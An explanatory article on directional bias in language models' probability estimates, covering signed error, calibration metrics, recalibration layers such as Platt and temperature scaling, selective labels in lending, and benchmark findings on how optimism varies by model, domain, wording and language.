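# Can recalibration correct directional bias in language model probabilities?

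## What is directional bias, and what does a recalibration layer do?

Language models can estimate probabilities, such as how likely a business is to fail or a patient is to recover, and lenders, forecasters, clinicians and officials act on these estimates. A model has a directional bias when its probabilities are consistently too high or consistently too low. A recalibration layer is a rule that replaces each probability the model states with a corrected one, usually based on how earlier predictions turned out.

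Suppose a lender uses a language model to screen small-business projects. For each application, the model outputs a probability that the project will succeed, and the lender funds the project if that probability is at least 0.70. One project has a true chance of success of 0.62, but the model outputs 0.72, so the lender funds it.

The harm from this error depends on how the 0.70 cutoff was chosen. Suppose that, per 100 lent, the lender earns 30 when a project succeeds and loses 70 when it fails. Funding then breaks even at a success chance of 70/(70 + 30) = 0.70. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for setting such a cutoff, which is to divide the cost of a wrong yes by the combined cost of a wrong yes and a wrong no. The resulting cutoff works only if the probabilities are right. At the stated 0.72, the lender expects to make 2 on the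 loan, but at the true 0.62 it loses 8 on average.

The figures are invented, but the set-up is plausible. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) includes a prompt in which a language model acts as a loan-risk analyst and estimates how likely an applicant is to default. Because default is the bad outcome, overestimating its probability makes a lender too cautious, whereas overestimating the probability of repayment makes the lender too generous. The sign of a bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which event the probability refers to.

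### Measuring a lean

The signed error of a prediction is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the lender's project succeeds, the signed error is 0.72 − 1 = −0.28. If it fails, the signed error is +0.72. Neither figure means much alone, but if 62% of many such projects succeed, the signed error averages +0.10, which means the stated probability is too high. A reliable average requires a fair number of cases. With 100 such projects, the standard error is about 0.05, so even an average error of 0.10 would be only about two standard errors from zero.

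The lender never sees the 0.62, because each project runs once and leaves one outcome. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by generating credit memos from a simulation whose probabilities they set. One fictional healthcare company, for example, has a 0.123 chance of default given what its memo discloses. With real borrowers, we can only compare averages over groups. The simplest such comparison is between the average predicted risk and the overall event rate. *Calibration*, a paper on clinical prediction models, uses the established medical term for this, "calibration-in-the-large". The difference between the two numbers is the average signed error.

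Calibration requires more than a correct average. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, give the usual definition: for every probability r that the model states, a share r of the cases given that probability must turn out positive. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bins. Fifteen forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on eight of those occasions (53%). The forecasts in most of the other bins were also too low, so the forecaster had a downward directional bias. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. A model that gives every applicant the overall success rate meets the definition but cannot help a lender choose between two applicants.

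The Brier score penalizes that kind of uninformative forecast. It is the mean of (stated probability − outcome)², and lower is better. For the lender's project, its expected value is the sum of 0.62 × 0.38 = 0.2356, which comes from chance and which no forecaster could remove, and 0.10² = 0.01, which comes from the bias. A ten-point bias, big enough to make a losing loan look profitable, therefore raises the score only from 0.2356 to 0.2456. Because the errors are squared, the score also doesn't show whether the bias is upward or downward.

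Expected calibration error, or ECE, throws away the sign too. To compute it, an analyst sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, drops the minus signs, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|

Here is what that does to two models, each of which rates 500 projects at 0.72 and another 500 at 0.42.

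| Model | Projects rated 0.72 | Projects rated 0.42 | Average signed error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 points too high | 310 succeed (62%) | 160 succeed (32%) | +0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 too high half the time, 10 too low otherwise | 310 succeed (62%) | 260 succeed (52%) | 0.00 | 0.10 |

The two models have the same ECE but need different corrections. Subtracting ten points from every rating fixes the always-high model. In the mixed model, the same subtraction would leave the weaker projects twenty points too low, because their ratings were already ten points too low. More generally, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) point out in *OptimismBench* that a model with an ECE of 5 points could be optimistic, pessimistic or neither. They found a directional tilt in all sixteen models they tested.

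The opposite errors in the table fall in different bins, but they are harder to detect when they fall in the same bin. Suppose a model rates all 1,000 projects at 0.72, but half are restaurants with a true chance of 0.62 and half are dental practices with a true chance of 0.82. The observed frequency is 72%, so the average signed error and the ECE are both zero, yet the lender still funds 500 restaurants at an expected loss. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) study this kind of cancellation in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*. They define a "miscalibration field", the expected error at each input instead of at each stated score. (They subtract the stated probability from the outcome, so a negative value in their paper means the probability was too high.) Finding a directional bias therefore requires computing signed error within each combination of domain, language and framing,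 as well as over the whole dataset.

### The chance of an event and confidence in an answer

Much of the literature on language models uses "calibration" to mean a match between confidence and correctness. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines calibration the same way for language models. The lender wants the probability that an event will happen, which is a different quantity.

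Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, distinguish problems with one right answer from future events, which are inherently random. A perfect system would answer a mathematics problem with confidence 1, but a perfect forecaster of the lender's project would still say 0.62. Cruz and colleagues had argued earlier that ordinary question-answering benchmarks cannot test how well a model expresses this kind of uncertainty, because every item has a fixed answer. They built their own tests from US Census records, in which people with the same listed characteristics have different incomes.

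The distinction matters for directional bias because converting a yes-or-no forecast into an answer with a confidence attached can hide the bias completely. Suppose the lender's model is ten points too optimistic, assigning 0.72 to projects that succeed 62% of the time and 0.28 to projects that succeed 18% of the time. For the stronger projects, its answer is "success" with confidence 0.72, and it is right 62% of the time. For the weaker ones, its answer is "failure" with confidence 1 − 0.28 = 0.72, and it is right 82% of the time. If there are equally many of each, answers with confidence 0.72 are right 72% of the time, so the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated even though its probability of success is ten points too high for every project.

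A model can also be overconfident without being directionally biased. If it assigns 0.72 to events whose true probability is 0.62, and 0.28 to an equal number whose true probability is 0.38, it is overconfident by ten points on every event, but its signed errors average to zero. Because overconfidence and optimism are separate faults, evidence that a method corrects one does not by itself show whether it corrects the other.

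Some researchers distinguish outcome probabilities from self-reported confidence. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Each forecast gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, plus a separate self-reported confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers do not treat this confidence as the probability that the model's pick is correct. A lender probably can't get either kind of calibration figure from a model's developer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

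### How a recalibration layer gets its numbers

To build a recalibration layer, an analyst collects past cases, each with a stated probability s and a label, the known outcome. The analyst picks a family of curves, finds the one that best fits those cases, and applies it to new cases. Guo and colleagues require that the past cases be held out from the model's training and assume that past and new cases come from the same distribution.

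Several standard curves use log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)). This scale puts a probability of 0.5 at zero and extends to infinity in both directions. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling replaces s with σ(logit(s)/T). The analyst fits one number, T, by choosing the value that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. Log loss is the sum, over all cases, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the layer gave to what happened, so confident misses increase it sharply. A T above 1 pulls probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With T = 2, a rating of 0.72 falls to 0.62, which happens to be right for the lender's project, but a rating of 0.28 rises by the same amount, to 0.38.

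Platt scaling replaces s with σ(a·logit(s) + b). The analyst again fits a and b by minimizing log loss, which is an ordinary logistic regression with the label as the outcome and the log-odds as the only input. The slope a has the same effect as 1/T. The intercept b moves every probability in the same direction. For example, with a = 1 and b = −0.455, a rating of 0.72 becomes 0.62 and a rating of 0.42 becomes 0.31. Clinical researchers fit the same equation to check a model's calibration. According to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, an intercept below zero suggests that predicted risks are too high overall, while a slope below 1 commonly goes with overconfidence.

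Isotonic regression replaces the formula with the non-decreasing step function that has the smallest squared error on the labelled cases. The analyst sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each outcome as its own step. If a step is lower than the one before it, the analyst merges the two and averages their outcomes, repeating this until no step goes down. Suppose five projects have ratings of 0.55, 0.60, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.80, and outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third outcomes are out of order, so they merge, and the corrected values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. A project rated 0.72 now counts as certain to succeed because of one success. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) warn in *Beta calibration* that isotonic regression can overfit in this way when there are few labels.

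Beta calibration replaces a probability s with σ(a·ln s − b·ln(1 − s) + c), fitted by logistic regression on two inputs, ln s and −ln(1 − s). When a = b, this is Platt scaling on log-odds, with c as the intercept. When a and b differ, the curve can bend one way near 0 and another way near 1. Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 leaves every probability unchanged. This was part of the motivation for the method, because the older logistic curve, which takes the raw score instead of its log-odds, has no such setting and so can miscalibrate a model that was already calibrated.

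These recalibration methods were first developed for other kinds of models. John Platt proposed his method around 2000 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw outputs are distances from a boundary rather than probabilities. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan brought isotonic regression to calibration in 2002. Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling in 2017 as a one-parameter version of Platt's method, after finding that modern neural networks were much worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier. The same formulas apply to event probabilities and to confidence in an answer. For example, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies temperature and Platt scaling to a language model's probability that another model's answer is correct.

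All four methods are scalar maps. Their only input is the stated probability, so a restaurant's application and a dental practice's application that both start at 0.72 get the same revised probability. A recalibration layer can also use the question. Dai, Teehan and colleagues train a small language model that takes the forecasting question and another model's stated probability as input and outputs a revised probability. Training it requires several thousand resolved questions.

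### Where a correction could sit, and why labels are missing

With the Platt layer at a = 1 and b = −0.455, a project passes the 0.70 cutoff exactly when the model's original probability is 0.786 or higher. The lender could remove the layer, raise the cutoff to 0.786, and fund the same projects. Alternatively, the model's developer could change the training so that the model outputs 0.62 directly.

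A correction can be made in the model, at the interface, or by the institution that uses the output. The interface is everything between the model's raw output and the person or system that acts on it, namely the prompts, recalibration layer and display. The institution here is the lender, which sets the cutoff and bears the losses. The loan decisions may be the same wherever the correction is made, but the three parties know different things. The lender sees which of its borrowers repaid but usually cannot alter the model, while the developer, who can, seldom sees who repaid.

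That qualification about repayment matters because every method above needs labels, which are usually in short supply. Often they arrive late. A football forecast can be checked within hours of kickoff, but a five-year loan may take five years to resolve, by which time the lender has probably changed models. Other labels never arrive. Cho and Koshiyama's test scenarios, for example, are written vignettes with no actual outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that loses track of patients who receive later care outside its network, though linking records can sometimes recover those cases.

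Labels often arrive only for the cases that somebody accepted. Statisticians call these selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as settings where they occur. A judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only after releasing them. Similarly, a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants misrepresent a credit model's accuracy across all applicants.

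The gap can be very large. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that recorded 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of the accepted applicants, 169 defaulted, a rate of 4.2%. The rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 1.7%, if none of the other 5,780 would have defaulted, to 60.8%, if all of them would have. The bank rejected the people it thought most likely to default, so the true rate is presumably above 4.2%, but the records are not enough to determine how far above, or to determine any model's average signed error over all applicants. More records of the same kind may not help. Mansouri shows that when past decisions control which outcomes are observed, even unlimited data can leave a predictor's risk undetermined.

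For the lender with the 0.70 cutoff, selective labels also make underestimates harder to detect than overestimates. If the model rates 0.62 projects at 0.72, the lender funds them and eventually sees enough failures to reveal the error. But the lender declines a 0.75 project that the model rates at 0.65, so it never observes an outcome that could help show the rating was too low.

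## How large is the bias, and does it vary by domain, framing and language?

We can check a model's answers against each other without waiting for outcomes. If the lender's model gives a project a 70% chance of success and, in answer to a separate question, a 45% chance of failure, at least one answer is wrong. Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench around this check and used it to compare models, domains, languages and ways of asking. Studies with real outcomes cover fewer models, but only they can show how far a model's probabilities are from what actually happens.

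### The size of the bias without outcomes

OptimismBench has 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six domains: academic life, business, everyday tasks, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, the owner of a neighborhood clothing store is deciding whether to sell online. The owner has basic computer skills but has never run an online store, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The model estimates the probability that the online store becomes profitable and, in a separate request, the probability that it does not. These two questions form an inverted pair. Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios so that reasonable estimates would fall between 20% and 80%.

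They call the score for a pair its Skew:

Skew = stated % for the good outcome + stated % for the bad outcome − 100

GPT-5.4's Skew averages +10.0 over all 60 pairs, but it was −8 for one scenario, in which the model gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. Each model's Skew has a standard deviation of between 6 and 12 points across scenarios. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average optimistic and a negative one pessimistic, although a model that overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question mentions also gets a positive score.

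The table gives the average for all sixteen models in English. For the fourteen that Cho and Koshiyama also tested in Korean, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic and Russian, it gives the range across all six languages.

| Model | Developer | Skew in English | Lowest and highest of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | Zhipu | +16.6 | +12.1 to +18.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Meta | +13.1 | +7.2 to +15.4 |
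| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | +13.1 | +9.7 to +15.1 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | +12.2 | +9.1 to +12.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | +11.2 | +9.0 to +12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | +10.3 | +10.3 to +15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +10.0 | +9.0 to +11.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | +9.6 | +8.9 to +16.0 |
| Mistral Small | Mistral | +9.6 | +9.6 to +20.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | +6.3 | English only |
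| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | +6.1 | +5.4 to +7.8 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | Google | +5.1 | +5.1 to +7.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu | +5.0 | +2.0 to +9.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | Google | +4.2 | English only |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | −5.1 | −6.9 to −4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | −7.7 | −9.1 to −7.7 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly two to three points either side of each English score, so every score is distinguishable from zero, but many neighboring scores in the table are not distinguishable from each other. The scores leave out answers of exactly 50, which Cho and Koshiyama treat as refusals. Including those answers changes no score by more than 1.3 points.

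Model size does not explain the differences well. Small models score 2.9 points higher than large ones on average, but Mistral's smaller model scores lower than its larger one, and Anthropic's Sonnet is more pessimistic than the larger Opus. Comparisons of models before and after post-training suggest that it shifts the bias in different directions in different model families.

Cho and Koshiyama also ran 15 control items that state the probability, such as a graduate program that admits 25% of applicants. All the models repeated the stated figure, so the average offset was 0.00. This rules out a simple fault in how the models read or report percentages. The bias appears when a model has to form its own estimate, which is how lenders usually want to use it.

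### The size of the bias against real outcomes

A Skew of +10 is a ten-point excess across two answers, neither of which has a known correct value, so it does not mean that either answer is ten points too high.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" on average, by 0.118 for GPT-4o, 0.071 for Claude Sonnet and 0.140 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the size of the error in current models.

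The questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, and the models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were extremely confident and right. By definition, the error on each flagged question is at most 0.05 in either direction, so GPT-4o's average error on the other 414 must have been between +0.14 and +0.18. Some of the flagged questions were probably easy, in which case removing them exaggerates the bias.

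A model can lean toward "yes" without being optimistic. If 35% of a set of questions resolve "yes", a model that answers 0.50 every time has an average signed error of +0.15. Spiro's calibration results fit this explanation at least in part, since questions typically resolved "yes" less than half the time when a model answered around 50%.

The three models' errors also have an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that together the models amount to "a single oracle with noise". Some of this correlation arises because every signed error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answered 0.50, for example, would have perfectly correlated errors. But Spiro cites a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still leave a bias of +0.11.

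The signed error can be much larger when a model predicts its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the other 87, the model's average stated probability was 0.617, and it solved nine (10.3%). The average signed error is +0.51, and the ECE is the same size because the stated probabilities were too high in every bin.

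That figure is subject to a selection effect because the model kept only problems it rated at 0.50 or higher, which favors problems whose ratings are too high by chance. Similarly, if a lender checks only funded projects, a model with no average bias over all applicants can look too optimistic among those projects.

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) gives a possible example of a shared lean in daily use. The author's own trading system recorded Buy and Sell calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks from February to November 2026. In calm markets, all three models made a call on 100 scored occasions, and 97 of these were unanimous Buys, although the stocks in the ledger rose over the following month only 53.2% of the time. After market falls, 95.6% of three-way calls were unanimous Buys, while the stocks rose 61.9% of the time. The ledger leaves out Holds, so these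 counts exclude any occasion on which a model chose Hold. A Buy is also not a probability, and a stock with a 53% chance of rising can be worth buying. Claude issued the smallest share of Sells, 1.8% of its calls, even though the only pessimistic models in OptimismBench were Anthropic's.

### Domain

Cho and Koshiyama find that domain explains very little of the variation in Skew. Their variance table attributes 38.6% to the model, 20.0% to the scenario and 1.4% to the domain, though the main text, which uses slightly fewer pairs, puts domain at 3.7%. They conclude that bias is mainly a property of the model.

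This conclusion is about models in general and can mislead someone who uses only one. The analysis assumes that a given domain shifts every model's score by the same amount. If health questions raise one model's score and lower another's, the shifts cancel in the domain term and become part of the unexplained variance, which is 40.0% of the total. The six models for which the paper gives scores by domain show a similar pattern.

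| Domain | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | Haiku 4.5 | Gemini Flash 3 | Gemini Pro 3.1 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | +9.4 | +6.3 | −0.7 | +2.4 | +0.8 | −5.8 |
| Business | +15.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +4.8 | +3.7 | −6.5 |
| Everyday | +14.7 | +9.3 | +8.3 | +8.1 | +3.4 | −6.4 |
| Health | +19.9 | +10.1 | +6.5 | +7.6 | +5.3 | −10.2 |
| Policy | +11.0 | +11.0 | +7.4 | +1.6 | +3.5 | −11.6 |
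| Project | +18.9 | +13.7 | +7.1 | +5.8 | +6.0 | −5.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini has its highest score on health questions, where Sonnet has its second lowest. The spread within a single model's column is what matters to a lender that uses only that model. Haiku's scores range from −0.7 to +8.3 across domains, which contradicts the paper's statement that domain does not flip the direction of the bias.

Haiku's change of sign is weak evidence, though, because each model's score in a domain averages only ten scenarios. Haiku's standard deviation across scenarios is 11.7 points, so the standard error of the gap between two of its domains is about 5.2. Its gap of 9.0 is less than two standard errors, and it is the largest of fifteen possible comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini's gap of 10.5 points is better evidence of a real difference because it is about 2.7 standard errors. Of the 36 domain scores, 35 have the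 same sign as the model's overall score. On these scenarios, the direction of a model's bias looks fairly stable across domains, but its size can roughly double.

Spiro's signed errors also differ by category. Averaged over the three models, they are +0.074 on 109 geopolitics questions, +0.079 on economics, +0.121 on health, +0.167 on society and +0.249 on 24 technology questions. The technology figure has a standard error of about 0.09, so the true gap could be small. The questions themselves may also explain some of the gap, since human forecasters on Metaculus were too high by almost the same amount, +0.250, on technology questions that resolved before ChatGPT appeared.

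A test of scientific forecasting suggests a bias in the opposite direction. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models when specific scientific advances would become public. All six gave dates that were too late on average, by 4.9 months for Llama 3.3, 9.5 for GPT-5.4 and 35.9 for GPT-4o. But the test includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. It leaves out those that took longer than expected or never came, so even an unbiased forecaster would seem to predict dates that were too late.

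Other studies report large differences between categories, but only in Brier scores, which don't show the direction of the errors. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions after the training cutoff, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.129 for weather and 0.229 for geopolitics, a much larger gap than any between Claude versions overall. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that eleven of twelve models did better on politics than on economics. Neither result shows that directional bias varies by domain, because Brier scores also depend on how often the questions in a category resolve "yes". If 10% do, a forecaster who always answers 0.10 scores 0.09, while one who always answers 0.50 on an evenly split category scores 0.25.

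In medicine, the available studies all find that models overestimate the probability of the bad outcome. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.3 Instant the records of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, of whom 19.7% died in hospital. Across four prompts, the model gave 38% to 67% of the survivors a probability of death below 0.5, and gave at least 89% of the patients who died a probability above 0.5.

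Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis, but their figures imply a minimum average signed error. With the prompt that included example cases, the model rated about 301 of the 435 patients at 0.5 or higher. Even if all of those ratings were exactly 0.50 and every other patient got 0, the average would be 0.35, against a death rate of 0.20, so the average signed error was at least +0.15. All the example cases were patients who had died, which may have pushed the ratings up. The same calculation gives minimums of +0.07 for the plain prompt and +0.02 to +0.03 for the two prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

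*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* reports a similar pattern in critically ill patients. A GPT model identified around 94% of those who died in hospital but around 22% of those who survived. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which studies a complication that can follow a brain hemorrhage, found slight overestimation in the later phases of care. The model classified patients as low-risk less often than intensive-care specialists did.

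According to both studies, caution can help when missing a dangerous case is worse than a false alarm. A hospital with accurate probabilities can be just as cautious by lowering its cutoff, and it then knows how cautious it is being. The questions in all three studies were about the bad event, so the results don't show whether the models are pessimistic about patients or tend to rate any named event too high. None of the studies covers lending or hiring, so a lender cannot assume that its model is biased in the same direction.

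### Task and wording

Some changes to wording or sampling settings have little effect. When Cho and Koshiyama described the person in the scenario as a stranger, the user or the user's friend, the scores of the two models they tested moved by less than two points. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, moved Skew by at most 0.8 points in four models.

Adding a sentence of context matters far more. For example, Cho and Koshiyama added to a startup scenario either that the founder had ten years of industry experience or that the founder had never run a startup. The average estimate differed between the favorable and unfavorable versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet. Both models kept the sign of their Skew. A founder's experience is real evidence, so a good forecaster would also change their estimate, and the benchmark has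 no correct answer for how much. The shift is best read as a measure of how strongly one sentence in a loan application can affect the rating.

A separate test suggests that models do not always use such evidence sensibly. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models series of scenarios in which the evidence grew steadily stronger in one direction, so the probability should have risen or fallen steadily. In English, the models' probabilities moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of the steps. Correcting for average bias would not fix these errors.

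The scores changed most when Cho and Koshiyama changed the task. Seven models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative. They then rated the significance of the opportunities and of the risks. The same formula gives GPT-5.4 a score of +10.0 on probability, −37.4 on recommendation and +21.1 on significance. Six of the seven models have negative recommendation scores, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B, and all seven have positive significance scores.

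This pilot used only ten scenarios, and its scores are hard to interpret as bias. The probabilities of success and failure have to add up to 100%, but the other ratings do not. One pair asks whether a council should approve a bike-lane proposal as it stands or postpone it for further study, and an adviser might reasonably rate both low. GPT-5.4's score of −37.4 means that its two recommendation ratings averaged about 31 out of 100. Its score of +21.1 means that it rated opportunities and risks at about 61 on average, and both can be important at once. The pilot still shows that a lender who asks "should we fund this?" cannot correct the answer with an adjustment fitted to probabilities of success.

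Some models favor "yes" when answering yes-or-no questions, and others favor "no". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models short statements containing words such as "probably" and "must", and asked whether a conclusion followed. They measured bias as accuracy when the right answer was "yes" minus accuracy when it was "no", so a model that always answers "yes" scores +1. Scores ranged from −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model to +0.84 for the smallest Qwen3 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34.

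When Hasan and colleagues replaced "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid" in yes-or-no questions, Sonnet's share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%, and Opus's from 10.0% to 66.4%. The logic was the same, though they acknowledge that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. The models had to answer directly, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. GPT-5.4-mini leans toward "no" on this test but has one of the highest positive Skews in OptimismBench, so a yes-or-no test does not reliably show the direction of a model's probability bias.

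Presenting a forecast as fiction hurts accuracy too. Lu asked models to write a script in which two well-known forecasters discuss an event after it has happened. The median Brier score worsened from 0.135 with a direct question to 0.199 with the script for OpenAI's o3, and from 0.154 to 0.184 for GPT-4.1. The scores do not show whether the script made the forecasts higher or lower.

### Language

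On average, language matters much less than the choice of model. Cho and Koshiyama compared seventeen models, including fourteen of the sixteen above, in the six languages. The standard deviation of the bias averages 1.5 points across languages for a given model and 7.2 points across models for a given language. No model's bias changes sign between languages, and the average over all models ranges from +6.5 in Korean to +8.1 in Russian.

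The exceptions are large enough to matter to anyone using those models. Mistral Small goes from +9.6 in English to +20.1 in Chinese, a gap of nearly five standard errors if its Chinese answers vary as much as its English ones. Llama 3.3-70B falls from +13.1 to +7.2, so no single adjustment for Chinese would suit both models. The language can also change which model looks safer. Mistral Small has a lower Skew than Mistral Large in English, but more than twice Mistral Large's Skew in Chinese.

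Asking a question in yes-or-no form may shift models' answers in different directions in different languages. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. He asked the same question about legal texts in English, German and Polish, wording it in several ways, for example as a choice between "Valid" and "Void" and as "Is this clause valid?" In English, all five models picked the second option more often when it became "no". GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 63%. Its rate also rose in Polish, from 57% to 69%, but fell in German, from 83% to 63%. Across the five models, there was no clear pattern in either German or Polish.

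These results do not isolate the effect of language, because the English material covers seven tasks, while German and Polish have one each, from different collections of documents. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a bias measured in English will have the same direction in other languages.

Language also affects what a model reads. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) collected about 93,000 predictions from four models on 111 prediction markets related to Ukraine, varying the news in the prompt while keeping the model the same. English-language news biased forecasts about territory, which were wrong 64% to 72% of the time. A model that already knew the outcomes had the same error rate, which suggests that most of the bias came from the text. Adding Ukrainian military analysis reduced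 the bias in all the models that did not know the outcomes, but their absolute errors improved only partly. The added sources were also more specialized, so language may not be the reason they helped.

OptimismBench translates the same scenario into each language, so its 1.5-point average leaves out the effect of differences in content. If a bank takes applications in two languages, the two groups of applicants will probably mention different things, and the bias of the bank's model could differ between them by more than the translated scenarios suggest.

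## Does a gap between two framings show which way the model errs?

The two answers in an inverted pair can be wrong by different amounts, and Skew adds the two errors together. Let p be the true chance of success in percent, a the signed error on the success question and b the signed error on the failure question. The model's answers are then

success answer = p + a

failure answer = (100 − p) + b

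Adding them and subtracting 100 gives

Skew = a + b

The true chance cancels out, so the score can be calculated without outcomes but cannot show where the errors are. A Skew of +10 is equally consistent with a = +10 and b = 0 and with a = −20 and b = +30.

A lender could also turn the two answers into one estimate. A 28% chance of failure implies a 72% chance of success, so the lender can convert the failure answer and average it with the success answer:

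average = (success answer + 100 − failure answer) / 2 = p + (a − b)/2

The average is still wrong by (a − b)/2, and Skew contains no information about that error. The lender's project, which has a true success chance of 62%, illustrates this.

| Type of error | a | b | Success answer | Failure answer | Skew | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent optimism | +10 | −10 | 72 | 28 | 0 | 72 |
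| Overclaiming | +10 | +10 | 72 | 48 | +20 | 62 |
| Underclaiming | −10 | −10 | 52 | 28 | −20 | 62 |
| Optimism plus some underclaiming | +5 | −15 | 67 | 23 | −10 | 72 |

With coherent optimism, the two answers sum to 100%, so they look consistent, and averaging returns the same 72% that led the lender to fund a losing project. With overclaiming, the model overestimates whichever outcome the question names, and averaging recovers the correct 62%. The success answer is 72% in both cases, but correcting overclaiming requires lowering both answers, while correcting coherent optimism requires lowering the success answer and raising the failure answer. In the last row, the model overestimates success and underestimates failure, yet its Skew is negative, which Cho and Koshiyama would call pessimistic.

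*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives a simpler example of coherent error, in which a forecaster assigns a fair coin a probability of 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails. Coherence is necessary for accuracy but does not guarantee it.

Hedging toward 50% also leaves Skew at zero. Zhu and Griffiths considered hedging as one of two explanations for how four older models, including GPT-4, answered questions about weather and politics. Suppose hedging turns every probability x into 0.8x + 0.1. An event with a 90% chance gets 82%, its opposite gets 18%, and the sum is still 100%. Comparing the probability of a whole with the sum of its parts can reveal the hedging. If a loan has a 10% chance of defaulting in its first year and a 10% chance of defaulting later, the hedged answers are 18% and 18%, which add up to 36%, but the hedged answer for defaulting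 at any time is 26%, ten points lower. Zhu and Griffiths found this kind of excess in all four models.

### What the label "optimistic" can support

GPT-5.4-mini's answers in OptimismBench average 57.3% for success and 55.8% for failure. Its Skew is +13.1, and its success probability averaged across the two framings is 50.8%. If the true success rate were also 50.8%, both answers would be about 6.5 points too high, which would be pure overclaiming. If the true rate were 40%, the model would overestimate success by 17.3 points and underestimate failure by 4.2, so it would be optimistic. At a true rate of 60%, it would underestimate success by 2.7 points and overestimate failure by 15.8, so it would be pessimistic.

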